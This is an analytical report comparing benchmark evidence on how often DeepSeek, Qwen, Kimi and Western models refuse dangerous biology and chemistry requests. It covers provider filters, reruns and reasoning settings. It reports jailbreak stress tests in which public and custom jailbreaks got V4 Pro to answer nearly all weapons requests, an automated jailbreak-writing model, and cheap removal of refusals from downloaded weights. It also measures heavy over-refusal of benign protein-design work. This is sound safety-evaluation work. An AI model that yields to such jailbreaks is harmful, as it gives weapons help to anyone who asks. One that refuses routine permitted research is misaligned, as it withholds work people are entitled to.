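SecureBio's July results don't cover the later releases Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In November, Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, ran BioTIER on all three for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces its first model, Beam. It tested 13 open-weight models in total, running the same 542 prompts three times each at the highest reasoning setting available.

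| Model | Mean refusal rate on the 398 dangerous prompts |
|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% |
| Beam | 64.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 61.3% |
| Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 | 35.9% or lower |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash | 35.9% or lower |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.9% or lower |
| The four other models | 35.9% or lower |

The six Chinese models in the table score at least 25 points below GPT-oss-120B, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. They answered between 97.7% and 100% of the harmless prompts. The three models at the top also have open weights, so open weights don't explain the low scores. Reflection AI had an interest in showing Beam to be safe, and it chose the judges, but GPT-oss-120B refused far more often than K2.6 or V4 Pro in both its test and SecureBio's.

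The July and November scores can't be combined into one trend. The same open-weight model, GPT-oss-120B, scored 47.1% in July and 61.3% in November, so the 14-point difference came from how the two teams ran and graded the test. That difference is as large as DeepSeek's whole gain from V3.1 to V4 Pro.

Several differences could have contributed. Reflection AI's three judges were Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese developer Z.ai) and GPT-oss-120B, so some models helped grade their own replies. SecureBio's judges read the reasoning and could decide that it contained an answer even if the reply was empty, while Reflection AI counted a completed but empty reply as a refusal. If a model was cut off before it produced any output, Reflection AI gave the reply no credit, which lowers the scores of models that reason at great length.

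Subtracting 14 points from every November score wouldn't correct for this, because the new setup's effect differs from model to model. GLM-5.2 scored 33.4% in July and at most 35.9% in November, so the new setup raised its score by no more than 2.5 points. Nobody has measured the effect for Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.7 Max, which were not in the November test.

Comparisons within the November test are more reliable because K2.6 and K3 received the same prompts from the same testers. K3 refused at most 35.9% of the time, so for Moonshot to have matched Google's rise of at least 33 points between generations, K2.6 would have to have scored below 3% in this test. In June, it refused nearly a fifth of the prompts outright. A modest improvement from K2.6 to K3 is therefore possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

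DeepSeek's V4 Flash and its successor, V4.1 Flash, also each answered at least 64% of the dangerous prompts. So did Qwen3.8 Max, which Alibaba released six months after Qwen3.5, so there is no sign that Qwen's refusals have started to rise again.

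## Do other tests of biology refusals agree?

Another test from spring 2026 covers R1, the model missing from BioTIER, and the later V3.2. V3.2 did no better than R1, which fits BioTIER's very low score for V3.1. But the two tests gave nearly opposite results for Kimi K2.6.

### How RefusalBench works

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 for *RefusalBench*. They wanted to know which models biologists can rely on for protein design, so they were at least as interested in over-refusal as in danger.

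The main set has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. Each group has the same kind of task with different targets. In one group, the task is to provide a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The target is a human protein in the benign prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline prompt, and a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates in the dual-use prompt. If a model answers the benign prompt and refuses the dual-use one, the target is the likely reason.

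Even the dual-use prompts have a plausible research purpose. A protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote, so refusing is not always right. For a clearer standard, Weidener and colleagues added 15 control prompts that every model should refuse. These prompts, whose text is not public, ask for usable steps toward an openly harmful goal and mention no medical or defensive purpose.

Each model received every prompt five times, giving 235 replies to benign prompts and 75 to controls. A short system prompt told the model that it was a helpful computational biology assistant and should answer as completely as possible. Three language models judged the replies to the benign prompts. For the controls, a simple program searched the start of each reply for refusal phrases and counted empty or filtered replies as refusals.

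Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical diagnosis, combines two of the resulting rates:

J = share of controls refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 for a model that refuses every control and no benign prompt, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the test, uses this version of J on its *RefusalBench* leaderboard. The paper's main analysis uses a harder version that replaces the controls with the dual-use prompts.

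| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Controls refused | J (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100.0% | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 0.97 |

A model can score near zero on J because it refuses almost nothing, like V3.2, or because it refuses almost everything, like K2.6.

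### DeepSeek R1 and V3.2

R1 refused in 11 of its 75 control replies (14.7%) and one of its 235 benign replies (0.4%), so its J is 0.14. V3.2 refused in one control reply (1.3%) and no benign ones, so its J is 0.01. Because both models refused almost no benign requests, J is close to the refusal rate on the controls.

V3.2 came out more than ten months after R1 and did no better, even on requests written so that any model should refuse them. The result supports the early complaints about R1, which answered about 85% of the controls without a jailbreak. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard includes V4 Pro, the first DeepSeek model to refuse noticeably more in BioTIER. The two tests are therefore consistent with each other. DeepSeek's refusals stayed very low through 2025, and any rise came in 2026.

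It is less clear that V3.2 is worse than R1. The 75 control replies come from 15 prompts, so R1's 11 refusals could come from as few as three of them. Some may not have been refusals, because the program counted empty replies as refusals. In a supplementary note, Weidener and colleagues put R1's benign refusal rate at 11.9% instead of 0.4%, apparently because the higher figure includes replies with no usable content. Subtracting 11.9% from the 14.7% for the controls would give R1 a J of about 0.03, close to V3.2's.

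The replies to dual-use questions are better evidence of a decline. R1 answered 59.1% of these questions in full and 36.2% in part, with caveats and omissions. V3.2 answered 87.2% in full and 11.5% in part, so it hedged less and refused almost nothing. But R1 always reasons before it answers, and the paper gives no reasoning setting for V3.2. It also doesn't specify whether R1 is the January or the May 2025 version.

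The system prompt also affects how often R1 refuses. Weidener and colleagues sent 36 of the main prompts to R1 again with different system prompts. R1 had refused none of them under the original instruction, but it refused 15.0% with no system prompt and 31.1% when told to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful agents. Two of the three judges had changed between the two runs, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the wording of one instruction may have affected R1's score more than ten months of new releases affected DeepSeek's. The experiment did not include V3.2, so it is unknown whether that model responds the same way.

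Qwen3 Next 80B refused nearly half of the controls and very few benign prompts. This result puts Alibaba ahead of DeepSeek, as in BioTIER, where all three Qwen models refused more often than DeepSeek's V3.1. RefusalBench includes only one Qwen model and one Kimi model, so it cannot show a trend for either company.

### The conflict over Kimi K2.6

K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models in RefusalBench, above every Claude model. But in both BioTIER runs, SecureBio's in June and Reflection AI's in November, it answered nearly all the harmless prompts and most of the dangerous ones.

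Differences between the prompts could explain part of the conflict. RefusalBench's prompts are requests for detailed protein-design work, while BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual. GPT-5.5 shows a similar split, refusing 57.9% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but answering about 98% or more of BioTIER's. Something about the protein-design requests sets off refusals in some models or services.

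Still, the prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Six of BioTIER's 144 harmless prompts concern protein engineering. K2.6 answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in SecureBio's run, so it refused at most about three and must have answered at least about half of those six. K2.6 also refused less than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in May. It would be odd for a model to refuse nine out of ten routine design tasks on its own judgment and then answer most questions about obtaining or modifying dangerous pathogens.

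Grading could also contribute, because the two tests treat empty replies differently. If K2.6 was cut off while still reasoning, BioTIER's judges would read the reasoning and could count the reply as an answer, while RefusalBench could count it as a refusal if the prompt was one of its controls. This could explain K2.6's perfect score on the controls. It is a weaker explanation for RefusalBench's main set, where the judges had a separate category for replies without content and put only 0.9% of K2.6's dual-use replies in it.

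The system prompt is a poor candidate. RefusalBench's instruction to answer as completely as possible should, if anything, have made K2.6 refuse less.

The remaining possible explanation is the access path. Weidener and colleagues reached their models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's Bedrock and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts. A filter on K2.6's route could have blocked most requests before the model answered them. RefusalBench records filtered replies as direct refusals, the category that holds nearly all of K2.6's refusals on dual-use prompts. A filter that reacted to biological terms in general would also explain why the refusal rate barely depended on the danger of the target.

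Weidener and colleagues argue that the access path matters, but their argument is about Anthropic. Of 2,223 refusals by Claude models, 99.8% had the same reason label, and changing the system prompt shifted results for the two Claude models tested this way by less than seven percentage points. Both findings suggest a filter or fixed policy outside the model's case-by-case reasoning. Weidener and colleagues also describe blanket refusal by K2.6, but they do not trace it to a filter and did not vary the model's system prompt. Marshall and colleagues do not discuss the conflict. Any explanation of the K2.6 result is therefore a guess, though a filter fits the evidence best.

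For someone who downloads K2.6, the BioTIER result is a better guide than the RefusalBench result. A filter can't make a model answer prompts it would otherwise refuse, so unless a host altered the model, K2.6's answers in BioTIER show how its weights respond when those prompts reach them. But a filter can make a model appear to refuse prompts it would answer, so RefusalBench's high refusal rate shows only what one user of one service would have received in May.

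### Kimi K3 with and without a filter

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026, Anzen Research) compared two ways of accessing K3, the successor to K2.6, in August 2026. One was Moonshot's service, reached through OpenRouter, with reasoning on and a provider filter active. The other was the official weights hosted by Together, with reasoning off and no provider filter.

| Setup | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
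|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service, filter on, reasoning on | 70% | 98% |
| Official weights, no filter, reasoning off | 4.0% | 86.5% |

The 66-point gap on harmless prompts is far too large to be chance with the 250 prompts Agarwal lists. Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the harmless prompts and to 93.1% of the biology questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Agarwal attributes these empty replies to Moonshot's filter.

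The audit has several weaknesses. One person carried it out, and its refusal prompts come from XSTest, a general set not about biology. An appendix gives XSTest figures that do not match the main results. The two setups also differ in both reasoning mode and filtering, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Reasoning that hits an output limit can leave an empty reply, although this seems unlikely to happen on nine out of ten multiple-choice questions. Running the unfiltered weights with reasoning on would separate the effect of filtering from that of reasoning mode.

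If Moonshot's service already had a similar filter in May, and RefusalBench's requests for K2.6 went through it, the 91.5% would no longer be surprising. Nobody has shown either, but the audit does show that a Kimi model can look extremely cautious on one route and ordinary on another. The BioTIER runs of K2.6 and K3 almost certainly did not pass through a filter like the one Agarwal encountered, since both models answered nearly all the harmless biology prompts.

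Without a filter, K3 still refused 86.5% of the unsafe prompts. Yet in Reflection AI's test it answered at least 64% of the dangerous biology prompts. The two prompt sets differ too much for an exact comparison, but K3's tendency to refuse unsafe requests evidently does not extend to much of the biology that SecureBio considers dangerous.

With the same model, results from Agarwal's two setups differed by 11.5 points on unsafe prompts. That is more than twice Kimi's BioTIER gain from K2.5 to K2.6, so it also weakens the evidence for that gain.

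### Changes without a new release

The date of a test can matter as much as the route. On 2 July 2026, SecureBio reran BioTIER on four closed American models, using the same model names, prompts and grading as in the first runs in May.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
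| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | About 0 |

The cause is clearest for Gemini, where blocks by Google's service accounted for none of the refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. SecureBio takes the shifts as evidence that companies modify their safeguards between releases. The changes went in both directions, so users cannot assume that a model's safeguards only get stronger.

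The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. LatchBio, a company that tests AI on biology tasks, found that the version of Grok 4.6 xAI was serving at the time handled dangerous and routine requests much better than versions it had tested earlier under the same name. Nearly all of Grok's refusals in that test came from the model, not a filter.

SecureBio did not rerun any Chinese model in July, so its reruns don't show whether the hosts of those models also changed their filters. This matters most for DeepSeek, because its 14-point gain from V3.1 to V4 Pro is about as large as the shifts in GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, which occurred without a new release.

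DeepSeek's low over-refusal does not rule out a filter either. A crude filter can block harmless questions too, as Moonshot's apparently did in August, but Gemini's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by 28 points while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about two points. A well-aimed filter on V4 Pro's host could therefore have produced the same pattern as better safety training. There is no direct evidence of such a filter, and training remains a plausible cause. Running V4 Pro from downloaded weights would show how much of the gain comes from the model itself.

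### BioSecBench-Refusal

A third biology test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), can't be used to compare DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi versions because it included none of them. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools, and all the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI or Google.

Its method is still useful for the K2.6 puzzle because it separates blocks by the provider from refusals by the model. The test has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, often in an attached file. Wintermute and colleagues searched each run's record for signs of a provider block, such as a fixed message or special code. On routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 40% of the time, and the model itself declined another 4%.

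The 44% total is a poor measure of GPT-5.5's own caution because it includes requests the filter blocked. The model refused about 7% (4 out of 60) of the requests that got past the filter. The test doesn't show how it would have handled the blocked ones, so its own refusal rate on the full set could be anywhere from 4% to 44%.

Most combinations also refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to the wording of a request, since the routine tasks contain more words like "pathogen" and the hazards are hidden in the data. Such a filter on K2.6's route would produce the pattern in RefusalBench, where harmless protein-design requests were blocked almost as often as dangerous ones. RefusalBench's records include the text of each reply, so counting K2.6's filtered replies would test this explanation directly.

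## Have refusals of dangerous chemistry requests changed?

The best-matched comparison of chemistry refusals is between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which Alibaba released about seven months later. With reasoning off, Qwen3 refused more dangerous chemistry requests than Qwen2.5. With reasoning on, the larger of the two Qwen3 models tested lost most or all of that gain. The test behind these results had no equally well-matched pair of DeepSeek models and did not include Kimi.

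The evidence for chemistry is much thinner than for biology. Unlike BioTIER, the chemistry test asked each question only once, had no harmless counterparts, and covered no model released after May 2025. It therefore leaves out every DeepSeek model from V3.1 onward and every Qwen model after the first Qwen3 releases. Some other tests include chemistry but don't report it separately. FORTRESS counts its few chemical prompts under CBRNE, and tests of Kimi K2.5 on CBRNE requests also combine the subjects.

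### The Shanghai test

The chemistry results come from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025, three of them with reasoning both on and off, which makes 21 sets of results. It measured chemistry refusals with two sets of questions:

- HarmfulQA, part of a larger science test called SciKnowEval, has 454 chemistry questions that a model should refuse.
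- The chemistry part of SOSBench has 600 prompts. Its authors started from NFPA 704, the American standard for labeling hazardous materials for emergency crews, and used a language model to develop varied misuse scenarios. Some of the prompts obscure the danger.

NFPA 704 covers fire and explosion hazards as well as poisons, so many SOSBench prompts may have little to do with chemical weapons.

Both tests also have a biology version, with 297 questions in HarmfulQA and 600 in SOSBench. The table shows the refusal rates for the Chinese models. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5, and V3-0324 is DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3.

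| Model | Reasoning | Chemistry, HarmfulQA | Chemistry, SOSBench | Biology, HarmfulQA | Biology, SOSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4.4% | 31.1% | 64.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 2.4% | 52.1% | 38.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 1.3% | 53.8% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Always on | 3.3% | 33.7% | 41.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6.2% | 47.6% | 82.8% | 22.0% |
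| Qwen3-8B | On | 4.0% | 47.9% | 66.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 13.0% | 72.2% | 79.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 3.1% | 41.8% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | None | 3.3% | 47.6% | 54.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Always on | 18.5% | 61.0% | 84.5% | 50.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B refused only 6 of the 454 chemistry questions in HarmfulQA (1.3%), but most Western models also had low refusal rates on this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2%, GPT-4o 10.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 21.8%. The same three models refused between 75% and 84% of the SOSBench chemistry prompts, so they were not generally willing to help with dangerous chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab calls the HarmfulQA questions explicitly harmful, but models may not distinguish many of them from ordinary synthesis questions.

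Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama tested, was the only model that refused nearly all of the dangerous chemistry requests (92.7%). The test had no harmless questions for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether the model recognized the danger or simply refuses many chemistry questions.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded that models have weaker safeguards in chemistry than in biology. HarmfulQA results support this, but SOSBench results suggest the opposite. In 18 of the 21 sets of results, including all ten in the table, the model refused more of SOSBench's chemistry prompts than of its biology prompts. The difference between the subjects therefore seems to depend mostly on which benchmark is used.

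### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

Between the two models of the same size, the refusal rate on chemistry HarmfulQA went from 2.4% (11 refusals) for Qwen2.5-32B to 3.1% (14 refusals) for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. This difference could easily be chance.

Qwen2.5-32B has no reasoning mode, so the fair comparison is with Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. The fair comparison for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on is QwQ-32B, which also reasons. The two smallest models make a third pair, though they differ slightly in size. The table gives the change in refusal rate for each pair in percentage points, with a 95% margin of error calculated as for the BioTIER pairs.

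| Versions compared | Reasoning | Chemistry, HarmfulQA | Chemistry, SOSBench | Biology, HarmfulQA | Biology, SOSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B | Off | +10.6 (±3.4) | +20.1 (±5.4) | +41.1 (±7.2) | −1.3 (±5.3) |
| QwQ-32B to Qwen3-32B | On | −0.2 (±2.3) | +8.1 (±5.5) | −5.7 (±7.8) | +1.2 (±4.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | Off | +1.8 (±2.9) | +16.5 (±5.4) | +18.8 (±6.9) | +9.1 (±4.3) |

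Refusals on the SOSBench chemistry prompts rose in all three pairs by more than the margin of error. On the HarmfulQA chemistry questions, refusals clearly rose only in the 32B pair with reasoning off. Refusals did not clearly fall in any of the 12 comparisons. The biology gains were also mostly in the pairs with reasoning off.

Qwen3 appears to refuse dangerous chemistry requests more often than the Qwen2.5 generation, at least on SOSBench. Better safety training could explain this, but so could better chemistry ability, since a more capable model may identify a prompt's obscured purpose. The laboratory also doesn't describe in its chemistry section how it graded the replies or which hosts it used, so it may have accessed the models in different ways.

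The reasoning setting affected refusals more than the move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 did. Qwen3-32B refused about 433 of the 600 SOSBench chemistry prompts with reasoning off, but about 251 with it on, fewer than Qwen2.5-32B had. Turning reasoning on also cut its refusals of biology HarmfulQA questions by more than half. Both modes use the same weights, so a user could undo the new generation's entire improvement by turning reasoning on.

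Reasoning doesn't have this effect on every model. On SOSBench chemistry prompts, turning it on barely changed Qwen3-8B's refusal rate and raised that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 78.4% to 93.9%. This fits the idea, raised by the BioTIER results, that reasoning helps a model refuse only if the model has had suitable training. Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-32B to refuse mainly when it answers without reasoning, but the refusal rates alone can't confirm that.

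### DeepSeek V3-0324 and R1-0528

R1-0528 refused more often than V3-0324 in all four tests. In chemistry, the gap was 15 points on HarmfulQA and 13 on SOSBench. In biology, it was 30 points on HarmfulQA and 38 on SOSBench. These gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Shanghai AI Lab's results are still not enough to show that DeepSeek's newer models refuse more. R1-0528 came out about two months after V3-0324, but it always reasons, while V3-0324 has no reasoning mode. The original R1 would have been a much better comparison, but Shanghai AI Lab did not include it. R1-0528 may have inherited its refusals from R1, which had already declined more risky questions than V3 in the China Unicom test, although that test did not cover weapons.

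The gap between DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models also weakens the BioTIER evidence for an improvement from V3.1 to V4 Pro. V4 Pro was tested with reasoning on. If V3.1 was tested with it off, it may have behaved more like V3-0324 than R1-0528, and the switch to reasoning could explain some of V4 Pro's additional refusals. However, reasoning alone seemed to add few refusals in other companies' models.

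R1-0528's results also show how much refusals depend on the wording of a request. It refused 84.5% of the biology HarmfulQA questions but only 4 of the 24 expert-level weaponization questions that Anthropic asked. The HarmfulQA questions can be blunt; one asks how to synthesize a named virus. A model that has learned to refuse such questions can look safe in one test but still answer a specialist who asks about technical details.

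### The February 2026 edition

The second edition of the Shanghai laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), has no new chemistry or biology results. It updates five other areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication.

The new edition covers newer models, including Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, an update of Kimi K2, as well as Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which is also in BioTIER. It includes no new DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues did not report chemistry refusals for any of these models, so their results can't be used to extend the first edition's comparison.

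Even a rerun of the old questions would need careful interpretation, because Qwen3-235B Thinking is about seven times the size of Qwen3-32B and a higher refusal rate could come from its size. A rerun would be most useful for Kimi, since K2-0905 has no reasoning mode and could serve as a baseline for K2.5 or K2.6 with reasoning off.

### Concordia AI's risk index

The main source for later models is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, presents the platform as the organization's effort to evaluate safety independently. The platform is not fully separate from the Shanghai work, since Concordia AI and the laboratory wrote the underlying risk framework together. They also share some tests, including SOSBench for chemistry and biology, so any flaws in those questions affect both.

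The platform covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, and loss of control. For each risk, it gives a model a capability score and a safety score, the latter based on measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises as a model's dangerous abilities grow unless its safety improves enough to offset them.

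An index like this can hide changes in refusals. For example, the first Shanghai report has a similar combined score for chemistry that averages five percentages: the shares of wrong answers on three tests of chemical knowledge, including WMDP-Chem, and the refusal rates on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. A higher score means a safer model.

By this formula, Qwen2.5-7B scores 41.3 and R1-0528 scores 38.8. R1-0528 is rated less safe because it has more chemistry knowledge, even though it refused four times as many HarmfulQA questions and nearly twice as many SOSBench prompts. That ranking may be right for total risk, but a reader who saw only the scores would probably guess that R1-0528 refuses less.

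The laboratory set its early-warning threshold at 51.3. Of the 21 sets of results, only the one for Llama 3.1 8B is on the safe side. All the Qwen and DeepSeek models are on the other side, so the threshold can't distinguish the older ones from the newer ones.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 17% in chemistry and 38% in biology. This measure tracks the riskiest model released so far, so it can never fall, and it could rise even if most developers were making their models safer.

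The results for individual companies were more encouraging. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the index rose at first and then declined, in both chemistry and biology. New versions are usually more capable, which raises the index, so a decline probably means that their safety scores improved. The report's main findings did not include a trend for Kimi.

For Qwen, this agrees with the rise in SOSBench refusals from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. For DeepSeek, it is harder to reconcile with BioTIER, in which V3.1, released in August 2025, refused less often than any other model. DeepSeek's models may have become better at refusing blunt requests like those in HarmfulQA, but not the more technical ones that SecureBio wrote. Or the decline may have happened between earlier models, such as V3 and R1-0528. Settling this would require refusal rates for each DeepSeek version, which a combined index doesn't provide.

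In the report's combined figures for all developers, 30% of models refused more than 80% of SOSBench's chemistry prompts, and 25% refused fewer than 40%. Chemistry refusals had barely improved over the year. On SOSBench biology, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of prompts, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. As in the Shanghai results, models refused chemistry prompts more often than biology prompts.

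The direction may have changed in 2026. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter. That would fit the biology results from the same spring, when V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 refused more than their predecessors. But the finding covers the whole industry and includes cyberattacks as well as chemistry and biology, so it can't show how chemistry refusals changed at any one company.

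Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. Its August announcement was headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The headline does not identify the threshold or the models, and it could refer to any of the four kinds of risk, so it is not evidence that a DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model crossed a threshold for chemical risk.

The index could also have risen severalfold without models refusing less, if their capabilities grew faster than their safeguards. In that case, both the May and the August headlines could be true. Some of the rise could also come from version 2.0, if it introduced harder capability tests or a new way of combining the scores. Scoring an older and a newer model from the same company with version 2.0, and reporting their chemistry refusals separately, would show which of these happened.

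## Do the refusals hold when someone tries to defeat them?

In May 2026, testers from FAR.AI sent DeepSeek V4 Pro dangerous requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused all of them. The testers then tried three jailbreaks, and V4 Pro answered at least 98% of the requests in every subject with each one. Jailbreaks have worked about as well on R1-0528 and Kimi K2.6. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also remove most of its refusals, and doing this to Kimi K2.5 reportedly cost $500.

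### CAISI's test of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably answered at least as many.

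A news report on the evaluation, Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), gives slightly different figures of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The two accounts may use different averages. In both, the three DeepSeek versions were within about six percentage points of each other. V3.1, the newest, apparently did no better than R1-0528. Because every DeepSeek score was so close to 100%, the test could hardly have shown a version getting worse, and it would have missed any improvement too small to stop this jailbreak.

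NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, but the gap between DeepSeek and the American models is too large to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test. Even with only 20 requests, DeepSeek would have answered about 19 and the American models about 2. The announcement also doesn't give separate results for chemistry and biology, and the examples in Ticong's article are phishing and malware. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence that R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak, but weak evidence about weapons.

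According to Ticong, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so a provider filter can't have affected their scores. Filters may have helped GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are closed. But gpt-oss has open weights, and it answered no more than 12% of the requests if Ticong's range includes it. An open-weight model could therefore resist this jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did.

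### CAISI's later reports

CAISI's next three reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models contain no jailbreak tests and no results on biological or chemical safety. CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking's skill in cyberattacks, programming, science and mathematics, along with its political censorship and downloads, and measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost. UK AISI and CAISI tested only the cyber skills of Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits.

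CAISI tested biology safeguards in its July 2026 report on another Chinese company's model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. It used a private set of sensitive biology questions and compared GLM-5.2 with models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models.

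The report gives these rankings without percentages, so it doesn't show how far V4 was behind GLM-5.2. It also can't show a trend for DeepSeek or Moonshot, because it includes only one generation from each. CAISI graded whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the details were correct. It tested the American models with their provider filters on and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a user's own machine. This realistically compares what users can get, but it probably overstates the difference between the models themselves.

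BioTIER and RefusalBench conflict on how often K2.6 refuses. In BioTIER, it refused less often than GLM-5.2, but in RefusalBench it refused more than nine in ten harmless protein-design requests. Without a provider filter, K2.6 answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than GLM-5.2 did. This agrees with BioTIER and makes it more likely that a filter on the service RefusalBench used to access K2.6 caused the high refusal rate.

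### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for the V4 Pro preview. The team used DeepSeek's own API and sent requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities.

| Method | Requests answered | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% | None |
| Public jailbreak, first shared for V3.2 | 100% | About 15 minutes |
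| Second jailbreak | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Third jailbreak | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

V4 Pro also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming while jailbroken. This matters because a jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. In CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, for example, jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail.

Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests or explain how they graded the replies. If 99.6% is a simple share of the requests, there were at least about 220, because a single failure in a smaller set would have produced a lower figure. The overall result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The times are harder to generalize from, because FAR.AI's staff break safeguards professionally. A beginner might need longer to develop the second or third jailbreak, but would only have to find and copy the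 public one.

FAR.AI's 100% refusal rate for direct requests looks inconsistent with BioTIER, in which V4 Pro refused only about a fifth of the dangerous prompts a month later. The most likely reason is that FAR.AI's requests were more openly harmful, since R1-0528 also refused blunt questions far more often than expert ones. A filter on DeepSeek's API could also have caused some of the refusals.

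The test shows that DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness by the time it released the V4 Pro preview, almost five months after V3.2. It does not measure a change between the two models, because FAR.AI reported no success rates for V3.2. On RefusalBench, V3.2 answered nearly all of the control requests without any jailbreak. If V4 Pro now refuses requests that blunt, DeepSeek has added a safeguard where there was almost none, but a jailbreak already in circulation was enough to bypass it.

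Developers can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and Struppek and colleagues use this result to warn about that risk. But they ran the test on DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could have blocked the public jailbreak with a filter without changing the model, so open weights don't explain this failure. Rerunning the same jailbreaks with the API's newer, stricter safety check turned on would show whether the check stops them.

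### A comparison of DeepSeek V3 and V4 Pro

*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, a July 2026 study from Shanghai AI Lab, includes two DeepSeek versions released 16 months apart. The lab built a model that writes jailbreaks for biology requests and ran it against 14 other models under the same rules. In one part of the test, the attacking model had up to 18 attempts at each of 100 high-risk biology tasks. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged any reply dangerous.

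DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were the only models that failed on all 100 tasks. Qwen3.5, also in the test, resisted at least one. GPT-5.5 failed on 60% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on 26%. The second part used 200 of SOSBench's biology prompts, and the attacks succeeded more often overall. Ten of the 14 models failed on all 200, and even Opus 4.8 failed on 59.5%.

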